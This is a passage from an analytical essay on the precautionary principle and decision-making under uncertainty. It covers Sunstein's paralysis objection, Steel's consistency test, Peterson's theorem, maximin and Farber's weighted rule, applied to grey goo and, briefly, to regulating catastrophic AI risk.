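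Neither text mentions research as a remedy, though both have consequences for it. Research alone does not prevent environmental damage, so it counts as a measure under Principle 15 only if it leads to a measure that does. The Wingspread burden of proof gives developers a motive to investigate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that under the opposite rule, "safe until proven otherwise", a company may deliberately avoid finding out about risks. But the burden of proof motivates research only when there is a developer to carry it, and in 1986 nobody was proposing to sell an assembler.

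### Provisional measures and further research

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives research a much larger role. The Commission wrote it partly to stop governments from using precaution as a pretext for trade protection, and it includes guidelines on when European authorities may invoke the principle and what they may then do.

Research has a role at three stages. Before invoking the principle, officials must identify a potentially harmful effect and have scientists evaluate the evidence as completely as they can. If the risk is still too uncertain to determine, officials choose a response, which according to the European Commission may be to fund a research programme. If they choose a restriction instead, it is provisional, and scientists should continue their research so that officials can review it. The Commission took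 this last requirement from a World Trade Organization agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, under which a country that restricts imports on insufficient evidence must look for the missing evidence and reconsider within a reasonable time.

The Commission ties the duration of a provisional measure to scientific progress rather than to a date, so a restriction can last as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on society. That is sensible for a food additive, which toxicologists can test. But if no experiment could resolve the uncertainty about a danger, a provisional ban might in practice be permanent.

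The Commission also requires measures to be proportional to the level of protection that society has chosen, consistent with earlier measures, and open to an examination of costs and benefits. A total ban is sometimes the only possible response but is often disproportionate. *The precautionary principle*, the European Union's summary of the document on EUR-Lex, explains that consumers must usually prove that a product is dangerous, except with products such as medicines and pesticides. Authorities can shift the burden of proof to a producer case by case but not as a general rule.

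### Strict and active precaution in nanotechnology

The dispute over precaution in nanotechnology was from the start partly about whether research should continue. Treder (2003), in *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology*, set out the position of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that expected molecular manufacturing within a few decades and wanted to reduce its dangers. He distinguished two forms of the principle. The strict form forbids action that might pose a risk. The active form requires people to look for less risky alternatives, use them where they exist, and take responsibility for the risks that remain. He gave Principle 15 as an example of the active form.

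Treder thought the strict form would clearly prohibit research that might lead to grey goo. He rejected it because nearly all research carries some risk, and because doing nothing has risks of its own. He named three: the world might find no other solution to certain pressing problems, less responsible people might develop the technology instead, and if nobody understood the technology, the world would be badly prepared for its misuse.

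Only the last of these is an argument for study. The other two are arguments for building the technology, and the Center concluded that the safest course was a single development programme whose products people everywhere could use under restrictions. The active form can therefore recommend developing a technology as well as studying it, which few supporters of the Wingspread statement would have welcomed.

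The strict form is also unclear about which research it covers. "Research that might lead to grey goo" plainly includes an attempt to build a self-copying machine, but it is much harder to see how it includes Freitas's calculations of how fast such machines could spread. Precaution and research have coexisted in official policy. O'Mathúna notes in *Taking a precautionary approach to nanotechnology* (2011) that the European Commission's code of conduct for nanotechnology research includes the precautionary principle.

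### Sunstein's objection

Treder's remark that inaction carries risks is the starting point of the best-known objection to strong principles. Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), takes a strong principle to demand regulation of anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however expensive the regulation. He adds that the risk must have some minimal scientific plausibility, since nobody wants to regulate whatever a stranger happens to worry about. The objection then runs:

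1. A strong principle forbids any course of action that carries a possible risk of serious harm.
2. The activity in question carries such a risk, so the principle forbids it.
3. Regulating the activity also carries such a risk, so the principle forbids the regulation.
4. Leaving things as they are carries such a risk too, so the principle forbids that.
5. People must do one of these things, so the principle forbids everything they could do.

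Sunstein thinks the principle gives no direction because, as he puts it in *Precautions & nature*, it "condemns the very steps that it requires". This is a different objection from saying that it leads people to regulate too much.

The objection depends mostly on step 3, for which Sunstein gives three reasons. Regulation can take away benefits. For example, strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but keeps good ones from people who may die waiting. Regulation can also lead people to replace one danger with another, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. Finally, regulation costs money, which may itself lead to deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy.

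His case of arsenic in drinking water involves the last two. In 2001 the United States government had to decide whether to lower the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. The stricter limit would cost more than $200 million a year, and estimates of the lives it would save annually ranged from 5 to 112. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, also cites three estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death in the population: $7 million, $15 million and $50 million. Dividing $200 million by each estimate gives the number of deaths the rule might cause each year through its cost.

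| Spending that causes one death | Deaths from the cost of the rule | Net effect if the rule saves 112 lives | Net effect if the rule saves 5 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | about 29 | 83 saved | 24 lost |
| $15 million | about 13 | 99 saved | 8 lost |
| $50 million | 4 | 108 saved | 1 saved |

The rule might also have led people to drink worse water. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that in parts of the West and Midwest, where the natural arsenic level could exceed 700 parts per billion, the cost of removing it had forced water companies to close. Their customers dug wells, which gave worse water than the companies had supplied.

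Both the old limit and the new one therefore carry a possible risk of death, so a strong principle forbids both. Sunstein does not vouch for the figures on spending and mortality, which other economists dispute. His argument only needs reasonable people to believe that the two are connected, because a strong principle requires no more evidence than that.

The table also shows why a strong principle leads to paralysis. Once a risk has passed the threshold, the principle ignores its size and likelihood, and so gives no answer. Someone who compares the sizes of the numbers can narrow the decision considerably. If the rule saves 112 lives, it is worth having on every row, so the decision depends on how likely the low estimate is.

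### Why the principle seems to give guidance

Many people feel guided by strong principles, which is puzzling if those principles forbid everything. Sunstein's explanation is that people overlook some of the risks when they apply the principle, and that well-known habits of thought determine which ones.

One habit is loss aversion. In experiments, people who had been given a coffee mug or binoculars valued the item far more than people who had not. People experience harm from a new technology as a loss, but they see the benefits that regulation prevents only as forgone gains. Opponents of genetically modified crops can therefore notice the possible damage to health and overlook the cheaper, more nutritious food that poor people might have eaten.

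A belief that nature is benevolent reinforces this, since it makes any human interference look risky. In one survey, 85 per cent of toxicologists rejected the claim that natural chemicals are generally less harmful than man-made ones. One estimate attributed 1,265 cancer deaths a year in England to ionising radiation, 25 of them to radiation from human sources.

People also judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people lists of well-known men and women, and people thought each list contained more of whichever sex had the more famous names. Sales of earthquake insurance similarly rise after an earthquake and fall as the memory fades.

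People sometimes focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect its probability. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, residents took precautions out of proportion to the danger, and Sunstein thinks it highly likely that some of these, such as driving further, put them at greater risk. People also tend to look at one problem at a time and overlook how a remedy affects the rest of the system. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet authorities moved 400,000 people away from the fallout. It is unclear whether this did more good than harm, because the move itself brought anxiety, depression and suicides.

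Clarke adds a simpler explanation. Cost–benefit analysis requires comparing options, but people usually apply a precautionary principle to one proposal at a time. They see the contradiction only if they think to apply the same principle to the precaution itself.

This psychology explains how people could overlook half of the risks, which is a reason to check for any they missed. It does not show that supporters of a particular restriction have overlooked any, and some biases work in the other direction. Sunstein mentions that people tend to be unrealistically optimistic, that officials neglect delayed harms, and that workers in dangerous jobs persuade themselves that the jobs are safe. Grey goo is new, man-made and horrible, which would lead people to exaggerate the risk. But it also has no precedent, which Dupuy and Grinbaum thought makes people disbelieve in catastrophes.

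### The charge of triviality

Critics combine these points into a dilemma, which Steel sets out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). They argue that a weak principle is true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that a strong principle is incoherent, because regulations carry risks of their own. They conclude that neither version adds anything useful to ordinary decision-making.

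Sunstein calls the weak versions a truism but concedes that they help counter public confusion and companies that demand unambiguous evidence of harm. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until people were sure it was a problem, so some people do reject the truism, at least when polled about a specific case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same reply using history, pointing out that in many cases opponents of regulation argued from the lack of proof despite positive evidence of harm.

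Steel's reply goes further. He treats the weak principle as a rule for choosing decision methods, which excludes any method that uncertainty can bring to a halt. Suppose an agency has to run a cost–benefit analysis before it can act, and the analysis needs probabilities that nobody has. The agency then never acts, although no official ever said that uncertainty was a reason for inaction. The weak principle is not trivial, because under it the agency would have to change its method.

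Clarke disagrees. He thinks the weak principle merely reminds analysts to count uncertain risks as well as certain ones, and he considers pure Knightian uncertainty rare. Generals, for example, cannot know how a battle will go, but they usually have some rational basis for thinking one plan more likely to succeed than another. Whether Clarke or Steel is right therefore depends on whether analysts can defend a number in the case at hand. Clarke's description fits arsenic, for which analysts had at least a range. An agency that insisted on a number for grey goo would have been stuck in the way Steel describes, because analysts had none to give.

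### Replies to the charge of incoherence

Defenders of strong principles often answer that Sunstein attacks a position nobody holds, because most versions concern only severe dangers. Many versions do have this limit, but the Wingspread statement as written does not. Some philosophers propose that a principle should apply only once the evidence for a harm reaches a fixed standard, but Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the evidence that the precaution itself would cause harm reaches the same standard.

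The Swedish philosopher Per Sandin suggested applying the principle within contexts where one danger stands out. On this view, a surgeon who gives a patient antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and the evolution of resistant bacteria is a separate discussion. Steel finds no justification for leaving resistance out, because it is a plausible and serious effect of giving antibiotics and a hospital ought to consider it when setting a policy on them. Sandin's proposal in effect recommends the narrow view that Sunstein identified as the mistake.

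Weckert and Moor tried to break the tie by distinguishing kinds of duty. Many people think the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good, and therefore that killing somebody is worse than failing to rescue them. If they are right, the risks on the two sides do not count equally. A company that sells a dangerous drug causes harm, while a regulator who holds back a useful drug only fails to provide a benefit, so the principle can require the regulator to hold a drug back.

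Clarke argues that this does nothing to resolve the paradox in many crucial cases, and that where it does give an answer, the answer is unsatisfactory. It cannot settle the choice between nuclear power and coal, for example, because both kinds of power station can kill people and the duty not to harm counts against both. If a drug would save a thousand patients but might kill one, and avoiding harm always comes first, the regulator must let the thousand die. Steel also objects that regulating is itself a government action. When a regulation harms people, the government has caused that harm while acting on a duty to protect them, which is a duty to do good. On that reading, the distinction counts against regulation rather than for it.

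### Steel's requirement of consistency

Steel's own answer starts from the three adjustable parts of a precautionary principle: the damage condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy. Each way of filling them in gives a different version of the principle. Steel requires the remedy to be proportional to the threat, which earlier writers on precaution had also said, but vaguely, and he divides this requirement into two tests. A remedy is consistent if the version that recommends it does not also recommend against it. It is efficient if no cheaper remedy is also consistent.

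The version "if an activity might possibly cause a catastrophe, ban it" would ban nuclear power, because a reactor might possibly cause a catastrophe. But it would also forbid that ban, which might lead to more coal burning and a climate catastrophe. This version therefore fails because it contradicts itself. To find another version, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel fixes the level of safety that people want, treats a failure to reach it as the damage condition, and chooses the least demanding knowledge condition under which some remedy is consistent. The result might be a rule that reactors must have a second containment wall, if nobody has comparable evidence that such walls cause catastrophes.

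This removes the contradiction by ruling out any version that contradicts itself. The drawback is that precaution sometimes recommends nothing, which Steel accepts. For example, if no version can consistently recommend a preventive war, then precaution cannot justify the war.

Sunstein anticipated amendments of this kind and replied that an amended principle increasingly resembles the weighing of costs and benefits. He is partly right, because both methods require people to consider the harm that a precaution might do. But Steel's test requires only a judgment about which harms have comparable support, and people can often make that judgment without assigning probabilities to the harms. The choice of knowledge condition is a weaker point in Steel's test. Where the evidence on the two sides is close, a small change in the condition decides which remedy survives, and an official who already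 favours one can set the condition to suit. Requiring the least demanding condition that works limits this freedom but does not remove it, because officials also choose the level of safety.

### Peterson's theorem

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson offered a different argument for incoherence. He claimed to have proved that precaution contradicts other requirements of rational choice, rather than itself, and that nobody can therefore use it to choose between actions. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the proof and rejects three of its premises.

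Peterson divides outcomes into fatal ones, which are bad enough to call for precaution, and the rest. People cannot assign probabilities, but they can say that one outcome is more likely than another. Four conditions then lead to a contradiction:

- Precaution. If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, people should prefer the other act, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
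- Dominance. If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, people do not prefer the other.
- Total order. People can rank all the acts, and the ranking contains no circles.
- The Archimedean condition. If an ordinary outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better ordinary outcome, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome makes up for it exactly.

A choice between two pesticides roughly illustrates the conflict. The second is less likely to kill people but improves the harvest less often. Under the Archimedean condition, some reduction in the danger exactly offsets the poorer harvests, making the two pesticides equally good. Under the precaution condition, people should prefer the safer one if the reduction is large enough to count. They cannot both prefer it and regard the two as equally good. Peterson rejected the precaution condition because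 the other conditions seemed reasonable.

Boyer-Kassem objects that the proof requires a complete list of possible outcomes, so it does not cover ignorance, where some writers think precaution matters most. The makers of CFCs could not have compared the likelihood of ozone damage under different policies, because they had not thought of it. The objection limits the theorem without refuting it, and it does not help the case for precaution about grey goo, because people can already name that outcome.

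He also rejects the Archimedean condition, which Peterson introduced for this proof and which is not part of standard decision theory. Precaution rests on the idea that some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit makes up for them. Anyone who believes this already denies that better harvests can offset deaths, so Peterson is assuming what defenders of precaution dispute. The objection is logically fair, but its force depends on what counts as fatal. People accept a slightly higher risk of death for an ordinary benefit every time they drive to a restaurant. The claim that no benefit can compensate is much more plausible for the destruction of the biosphere than for a small extra chance of a road accident.

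Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson's precaution condition does not capture what people mean by precaution, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Suppose one act has a 10 per cent chance of a single fatal outcome, and another has five separate fatal outcomes with a 5 per cent chance each. If the difference between 10 and 5 per cent is large enough to count, the condition favours the second act. A cautious person would choose the first, because the second has a 25 per cent total chance of a fatal outcome.

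Boyer-Kassem concludes that precaution may still be a coherent rule for choosing actions, but he does not argue that it is a good one. Even if Peterson were right, his argument would not refute the weak principle, because that principle does not select actions. Peterson also accepted that precaution could guide beliefs or constrain how people make decisions.

### Whether research triggers the paralysis

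Sunstein observes that every regulatory tool has a corresponding precautionary principle. One of his examples would require those who expose people to a potential risk to disclose what they know. A principle whose remedy is research is another of this kind, and his objection can be raised against it just as it can against a ban.

Two of Sunstein's three reasons for thinking that regulation is risky hardly apply to a study of assemblers, because it keeps no medicine from patients and moves nobody back to a more dangerous technology. The third applies on a tiny scale. If $7 million of spending causes one death, a $1 million study causes a seventh of a death, which is far too little harm to meet the Rio damage condition. A strong principle with no minimum level of harm would forbid even the study, but that is a reason to reject such a principle rather than to worry about the study.

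Research can also do harm by helping somebody build the thing the researchers fear. This is a problem for the "study it" principle described earlier, whose knowledge condition requires only a mechanism that breaks no law of physics. Scientists who investigate whether assemblers are feasible may work out part of how to make one, somebody else may work out the rest, and the machines may escape. Since that sequence breaks no law of physics either, the principle recommends against the same study it recommends, and so fails Steel's test of consistency.

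The remedy is to require more than physical possibility, such as some evidence for each step of the mechanism. Calculations of how replicators would spread are then easy to defend, because nobody has evidence that the calculations lead to disaster. Building a replicator as an experiment is far harder to defend, since any evidence that replicators are dangerous is evidence against building one. A ban on the whole field is also harder to defend than the calculations, because it would stop work that might protect people from other dangers. Study is therefore easier to justify consistently than a ban, but only if it excludes making the dangerous object.

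Sunstein similarly suggests that weak evidence of harm might support only further research, somewhat stronger evidence might support telling the public, and still stronger evidence might support regulatory controls. He also thinks that gathering information is sometimes far better than responding to the worst case, at least when the response creates dangers itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by the economist Alan Randall that builds the same idea into the principle, so that the more likely a remedy is to produce new evidence, the less evidence people should need before they adopt it. This makes sense because people can learn from the results of a study that it was a mistake, but a mistaken ban can prevent them from finding out.

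Research, unlike a ban, can become a reason to put off other action. A company that wants to keep selling a harmful product has a reason to ask for another study. Principle 15 and Steel's rule against continual delay both count against using research this way. The European Commission's arrangement avoids the problem by allowing a restriction to stay in force while scientists study the risk. Whether a restriction is justified in the meantime depends on the evidence for the harm and on the restriction's disadvantages, so a case for the study does not settle it.

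### What a weak principle leaves open

The weak principle does not need this defence, because it cannot paralyse anyone. But it removes only one objection to studying a possibility. Under it, a research council may not reject a proposal on assemblers because nobody has proved that they are dangerous, but it may still do so because the mechanism is far-fetched, the researchers have no promising method, or the money would save more lives in a hospital. Nordmann's complaint about wasted attention is of this last kind, so the weak principle does not answer it.

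The principle also does not rank one possibility above another. Nobody had proved that polywater was harmless in 1969 or that assemblers were in 1986. Lack of proof was no excuse for ignoring either, but a funder could not use it to decide which to study first or for how long. The reference to cost-effectiveness in Principle 15 helps a little, because it rules out an expensive programme where a week of calculation would do. But to apply it, the funder needs some idea of what the research is likely to find.

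The European Commission's guidelines come closer to a criterion. Officials must first identify a potentially harmful effect, and the guidelines link the decision to have scientists examine it straight away to a "less theoretical and more concrete perception of the risk". Officials should also consider a view held by only a minority of scientists, provided that those scientists are credible and reputable. Disagreement among chemists about assemblers would therefore not have been a reason to drop the subject. But the guidelines do not explain how concrete the perception has to be, and officials must judge which scientists are credible before anyone has done the research that might show it.

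## Planning for the worst case when probabilities are unknown

A research council that accepts the weak principle still has to decide whether to fund work on assemblers without a probability for grey goo. Under maximin, the best-known rule for such choices, the council would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It would list and rank the possible outcomes of each option without estimating their probabilities.

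In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated the maximin rule with a simple choice. If you choose A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. If you choose B, you will receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Being shot is worse than a slap, so B is the maximin choice, and most people who knew nothing else would choose it too.

Sunstein (2024) points out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that probabilities can change which option is better. Suppose A has a 99.99999 per cent chance of paying $100 and B has a 99.99999 per cent chance of bringing the slap. A might then be the better choice, but maximin still selects B. Using maximin when good probabilities are available means ignoring them, so its defenders recommend it only when probabilities are unknown, and even then only under further conditions.

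### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The conditions come from the philosopher John Rawls, who in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He thought they would use maximin, but he called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances:

1. People cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or can do so only very insecurely.
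2. They care very little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree. Someone who rejects the rule in those circumstances risks disaster for something they hardly want.

Gardiner turned this into what he called the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, under which people should take precautions against the worst case when the conditions hold. He added that only realistic outcomes count, which limits the principle to credible threats. The principle needs this limit because people can imagine a disaster following from anything. For example, the slap on the wrist might break the skin and start a fatal infection. If that counted, both of Gardiner's options would end in death at worst,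 and maximin would give no reason to prefer either one.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, where people pay a modest premium to avoid a ruinous loss. He also thought climate change met the conditions for using maximin, because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable for the world economy. Sunstein disagrees about the cost. He thinks countries following maximin on climate would spend so much so quickly that energy prices would rise steeply and many people would become poorer. Gardiner's other example was genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster had applied similar reasoning to nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date, which is a warning against judging too confidently that a particular technology meets the conditions.

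Rawls's second condition is the hardest to meet, because people usually care a great deal about the possible gains from a new technology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reading by Jonathan Aldred that makes it easier to meet, in which people "care little" for the gains if no gain of that kind could outweigh the worst outcome. Cheap energy, for example, might be very valuable and still not be worth any chance of losing the biosphere. But when the worst outcome is extinction, this reading makes the second condition follow almost automatically from the third. Almost the only remaining limit on the principle is then the requirement that threats be realistic.

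In *There is no core to precaution* (2009), the philosopher Mariam Thalos objects to the search for a core. Thalos disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases and argues that a collection of practices from navigation matches them better. These practices belong to different stages, from first noticing a problem to resolving it, and nobody can rank them as weaker or stronger versions of one another. A ship's crew, for example, might post a lookout, slow down in fog and carry lifeboats.

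If Thalos is right, Gardiner has described one kind of precaution rather than its essence. His principle could still be good advice where its conditions hold, but research might then be justified, as a lookout is, for reasons that have little to do with worst cases.

### Sunstein's principle for catastrophes

Sunstein thinks that strong precautionary principles forbid every option, but he defends a principle for catastrophes. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear*, Sunstein (2005) called it the Anti-Catastrophe Principle and based it on maximin. He argued that when regulators face catastrophic risks whose probabilities are unknown, they might do best to identify the worst cases and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them.

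A year later, Sunstein (2006) renamed and broadened the principle in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. He argues that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians may delay without justification when they would have to pay for a precaution now and its benefits would come much later. And regulators sometimes face uncertainty rather than risk.

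Only the last reason involves maximin. Dismissing a small chance of an enormous loss is a mistake in ordinary cost–benefit analysis. Correcting that mistake, or a politician's habit of delay, requires no special rule for the worst case. Much of Sunstein's principle would therefore still hold if maximin were indefensible.

Sunstein's 2024 paper returns to maximin, with AI as one of the main examples. Some people think that AI creates an uncertain risk of catastrophe, including human extinction, and Sunstein asks what regulators should do if no probability is available. He first considers ways to avoid the problem. If regulators know the range of costs and benefits, they can sometimes act without knowing the exact values. A cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth adopting anywhere in that range. But if the harm from a technology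 might be anything from zero to extinction, and its benefits anything from zero to trillions of dollars, the ranges overlap and regulators can't use this method to decide.

Another approach is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, since people with no information have no more reason to believe this than to believe anything else about the probabilities. The result also depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. "Catastrophe" has a probability of one half if the only alternative is "no catastrophe", but one third if the alternatives are "minor harm" and "no harm".

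### Four objections to maximin

Sunstein then defends maximin against four objections, moving from the weakest to the strongest. One is that the rule is trivial when its conditions hold. If people can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for a dollar, of course they should. Sunstein largely grants this but replies that real decisions are seldom so easy. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Eliminating the worst case for every possible pandemic might require people to stay at home day after day. Regulators could follow maximin when it requires such large sacrifices only by dropping Rawls's second condition, and Sunstein thinks it far from obvious that they should.

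Economists also objected to Rawls that only someone with infinite risk aversion would use maximin. For example, one option might offer a 99.9999 per cent chance of great wealth and a 0.0001 per cent chance of something terrible, and another a 60 per cent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 per cent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects the second option, which seems absurd. Sunstein answers that the example doesn't apply because it gives the probabilities, and maximin is for people who don't know them. He accepts that the objection has force when people know the probability lies within a narrow range of small numbers, such as 0.02 to 0.05 per cent.

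*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case, which helps to explain why the two sides disagree. Some people cannot assign sharp probabilities and think it right to decide as if the true ones were unfavourable. Others give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities. The economists object to this extra weight, which would have to be infinite to yield maximin. Sunstein's defence relies only on the absence of probabilities, so he need not accept any particular attitude to known risks.

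That defence fails if probabilities are never absent. The economist Milton Friedman held that people may be treated as if they assigned a number to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Somebody who boards a plane, for example, evidently thinks a crash very unlikely. Sunstein agrees that choices reveal such numbers but denies that they show what anybody knows. An observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. He also imagines offering you a draw from an urn of 250 blue and green balls, without disclosing the proportions. A blue ball wins you $1,000 and a green one costs you $1,000. You could accept or decline, but your decision would not show what is in the urn. Sunstein likewise sees no basis on which anyone could say whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within fifty years is 10 per cent, 20 or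 60.

The remaining objection is that Knightian uncertainty is rare. Sunstein mostly agrees, since regulators can usually give a range for the risk of a catastrophe, perhaps between 1 and 5 per cent. He maintains only that such exotic cases occur and that "we are living with some of them".

This concession is important, despite its brief treatment. Someone who knows that a probability lies between 1 and 5 per cent does not need maximin, because even 1 per cent would justify a great deal of effort to prevent extinction. That reasoning fails if the range is zero to 5 per cent, since a probability of zero would justify no effort. Grey goo in 1986 was such a case, because chemists could have agreed on an upper limit more easily than on any lower limit above zero.

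### What the sizes of the outcomes can decide

Even without probabilities, people often know roughly how much better or worse one outcome is than another. In an example from Sunstein, one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and the other's from −6 to 15. Maximin selects the first option because its worst outcome is less bad. Whether that is sensible depends on what the numbers stand for. There is little reason to follow maximin if 15 is much better than 10 and people hardly mind the difference between −5 and −6, but there is a strong reason if that difference is a matter of life and death.

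A rule that the legal scholar Daniel Farber recommends makes the trade-off explicit. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes that people score each option by averaging its worst and best outcomes, with a weight α on the worst:

score = α × (worst outcome) + (1 − α) × (best outcome)

A person who sets α at 1 considers only the worst case, which is the maximin rule. Setting α at 0.5 gives the best and worst cases equal weight.

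| | Best | Worst | Score if α = 1 | Score if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious option | 10 | −5 | −5 | 2.5 |
| Bold option | 15 | −6 | −6 | 4.5 |

The cautious option wins only if α is greater than 5/6, so a person would have to be very pessimistic to choose it. If the worst outcome is −1,000 instead of −6, the cautious option wins whenever α is greater than 5/1,000, or half of one per cent, and almost everybody would choose it, including optimists. With a loss this large, the disagreement about pessimism that decided the original example no longer matters much.

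Farber obtains a similar result for climate change. His worst case is the collapse of the world economy, a loss of $1,000 trillion, and his best case is a $1 trillion benefit from warming. Even with α at 0.01, the cost of doing nothing comes to about $9 trillion. He reaches a milder conclusion for nanotechnology because its possible benefits are very large. He would not hold back research and development, but he would fund sustained safety research and, until more is known, restrict uses that might expose the public to untested particles.

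People using the formula must still decide which worst case is plausible enough to enter. The known nanotechnology hazards that Farber lists come from small particles, some of which damage the lungs of mice. If someone entered the loss of the biosphere instead, the formula would require stopping the whole field at almost any value of α. Farber's method therefore depends on a judgment of credibility, as Gardiner's does.

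Sunstein thinks regulators can do a crude cost–benefit analysis of whether to follow maximin, by asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much they would lose by avoiding it. In his example, allowing a technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. Following maximin would mean banning it, but regulators who do not consider $10 million a serious loss should allow it.

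Anyone applying maximin should also consider the number of hazards. Suppose a society faces a thousand possible catastrophes whose probabilities are unknown and a thousand lesser but serious dangers, some of them 90 per cent likely. Eliminating any one of these hazards is expensive. Under maximin, the society would spend its money on the possible catastrophes first. It might run out after eliminating one, leaving it poor and exposed to dangers that are highly likely. Nordmann's complaint about wasted attention therefore applies to money too, and this is a serious problem for anyone who treats every unrefuted catastrophe as a worst case.

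Precautions can also prevent what Sunstein, following Arden Rowell, calls "miracles". A medicine or energy source that nobody has invented yet might save more lives than any precaution, but a regulator who looks only at the worst case ignores that possible benefit. Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not itself cause extreme losses.

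He concludes that decision theory does not settle the hardest cases. He considers strong protective measures reasonable, including for AI, when the danger is a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability and it would be imprudent to "wait and learn". He accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions as a result. This claim is weaker than saying that such measures are required. It also depends heavily on waiting being imprudent. If people could learn enough in time by studying the danger, his conclusion would not support restrictions in the meantime.

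### The case for cost–benefit analysis

Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2022) thinks regulators should not use maximin for catastrophes. His essay for the Institute for Law & AI, *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, begins with a policymaker who has heard from some experts that AI might be an existential threat and from others that it is not. Governments usually ignore the problem in such situations, which he considers a mistake. He wants American agencies to quantify the costs and benefits of policies on catastrophic risk and to report every year on the catastrophic risks within their field.

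Phillips-Robins's main argument is that policymakers cannot avoid probabilities. A person at a pedestrian crossing may refuse to say how likely a car is to hit them, but they must either cross or stay where they are. A policymaker must also choose a policy, even if that policy is to do nothing, and the choice amounts to a bet that the policy's benefits outweigh its disadvantages. People are bad at estimating probabilities, but he argues that they should learn to make better estimates, since intuitions about precaution are open to the same biases.

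This argument shows that every decision implies a probability, which Sunstein also accepts, but not that the probability can guide the decision. An official who refused to fund work on assemblers in 1986 was acting as if grey goo were very unlikely, but that probability followed from the refusal, so the official could not have used it to decide. The argument is more persuasive where forecasters have data to improve on, as they do with pandemics. For a technology without precedent, following the advice to make better estimates would mostly mean doing research.

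Phillips-Robins also doubts that a plausibility threshold makes precaution defensible. He argues that people have to use numbers to set the threshold, and might as well use the same numbers to weigh costs against benefits. But the threshold need not be numerical if "credible" means "supported" rather than "likely".

He acknowledges that his method has limits. Some quantities, such as the death tolls of pandemics, have "fat tails", which means that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put a 90 per cent chance on two to five degrees of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which leaves about 5 per cent for more than five degrees. Nobody knows whether the distribution is a bell curve, which would make more than six degrees unlikely, or has a fat tail, which would put the chance of more than ten degrees above 1 per cent.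 The economist Martin Weitzman showed that under certain assumptions a fat tail makes the expected loss infinite, so that society should spend nearly everything it has on prevention.

Very small probabilities can also distort cost-benefit calculations. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner gave $600 trillion as a minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction. At that value, a one in a million chance of extinction costs $600 million, and a programme that might conceivably prevent it could displace one that would almost certainly save thousands of people from air pollution. Phillips-Robins therefore asks agencies to make a convincing case in words whenever a calculation depends on tiny probabilities of enormous effects. He also says that a claim to save billions of lives is a sign that something has gone wrong in the evaluation, and that people should trust the estimate less as the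 claimed benefit grows.

With this addition, he and Sunstein are closer than their labels imply. Sunstein ends up weighing costs and benefits roughly, without probabilities, while Phillips-Robins weighs them numerically but with a result that people should not trust on its own. They differ most when the only available number is a guess. Phillips-Robins would write it down and then look for reasons to support it, and Sunstein would leave it out.

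The guidance that Phillips-Robins wanted to amend, Circular A-4, has since changed twice. In it, the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, explains to agencies how to analyse proposed regulations. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the office replaced the 2003 version with a new one that applied to proposed rules from March 2024, then rescinded the new one in February 2025 and reinstated the old. Shapiro explains in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that the new version had, among other changes, lowered the rate at which agencies discount future benefits. This rate greatly affects how much weight distant catastrophes receive. At 7 per cent a year, a loss of $1 million a century from now counts as about $1,150 today, and at 2 per cent as about $138,000.

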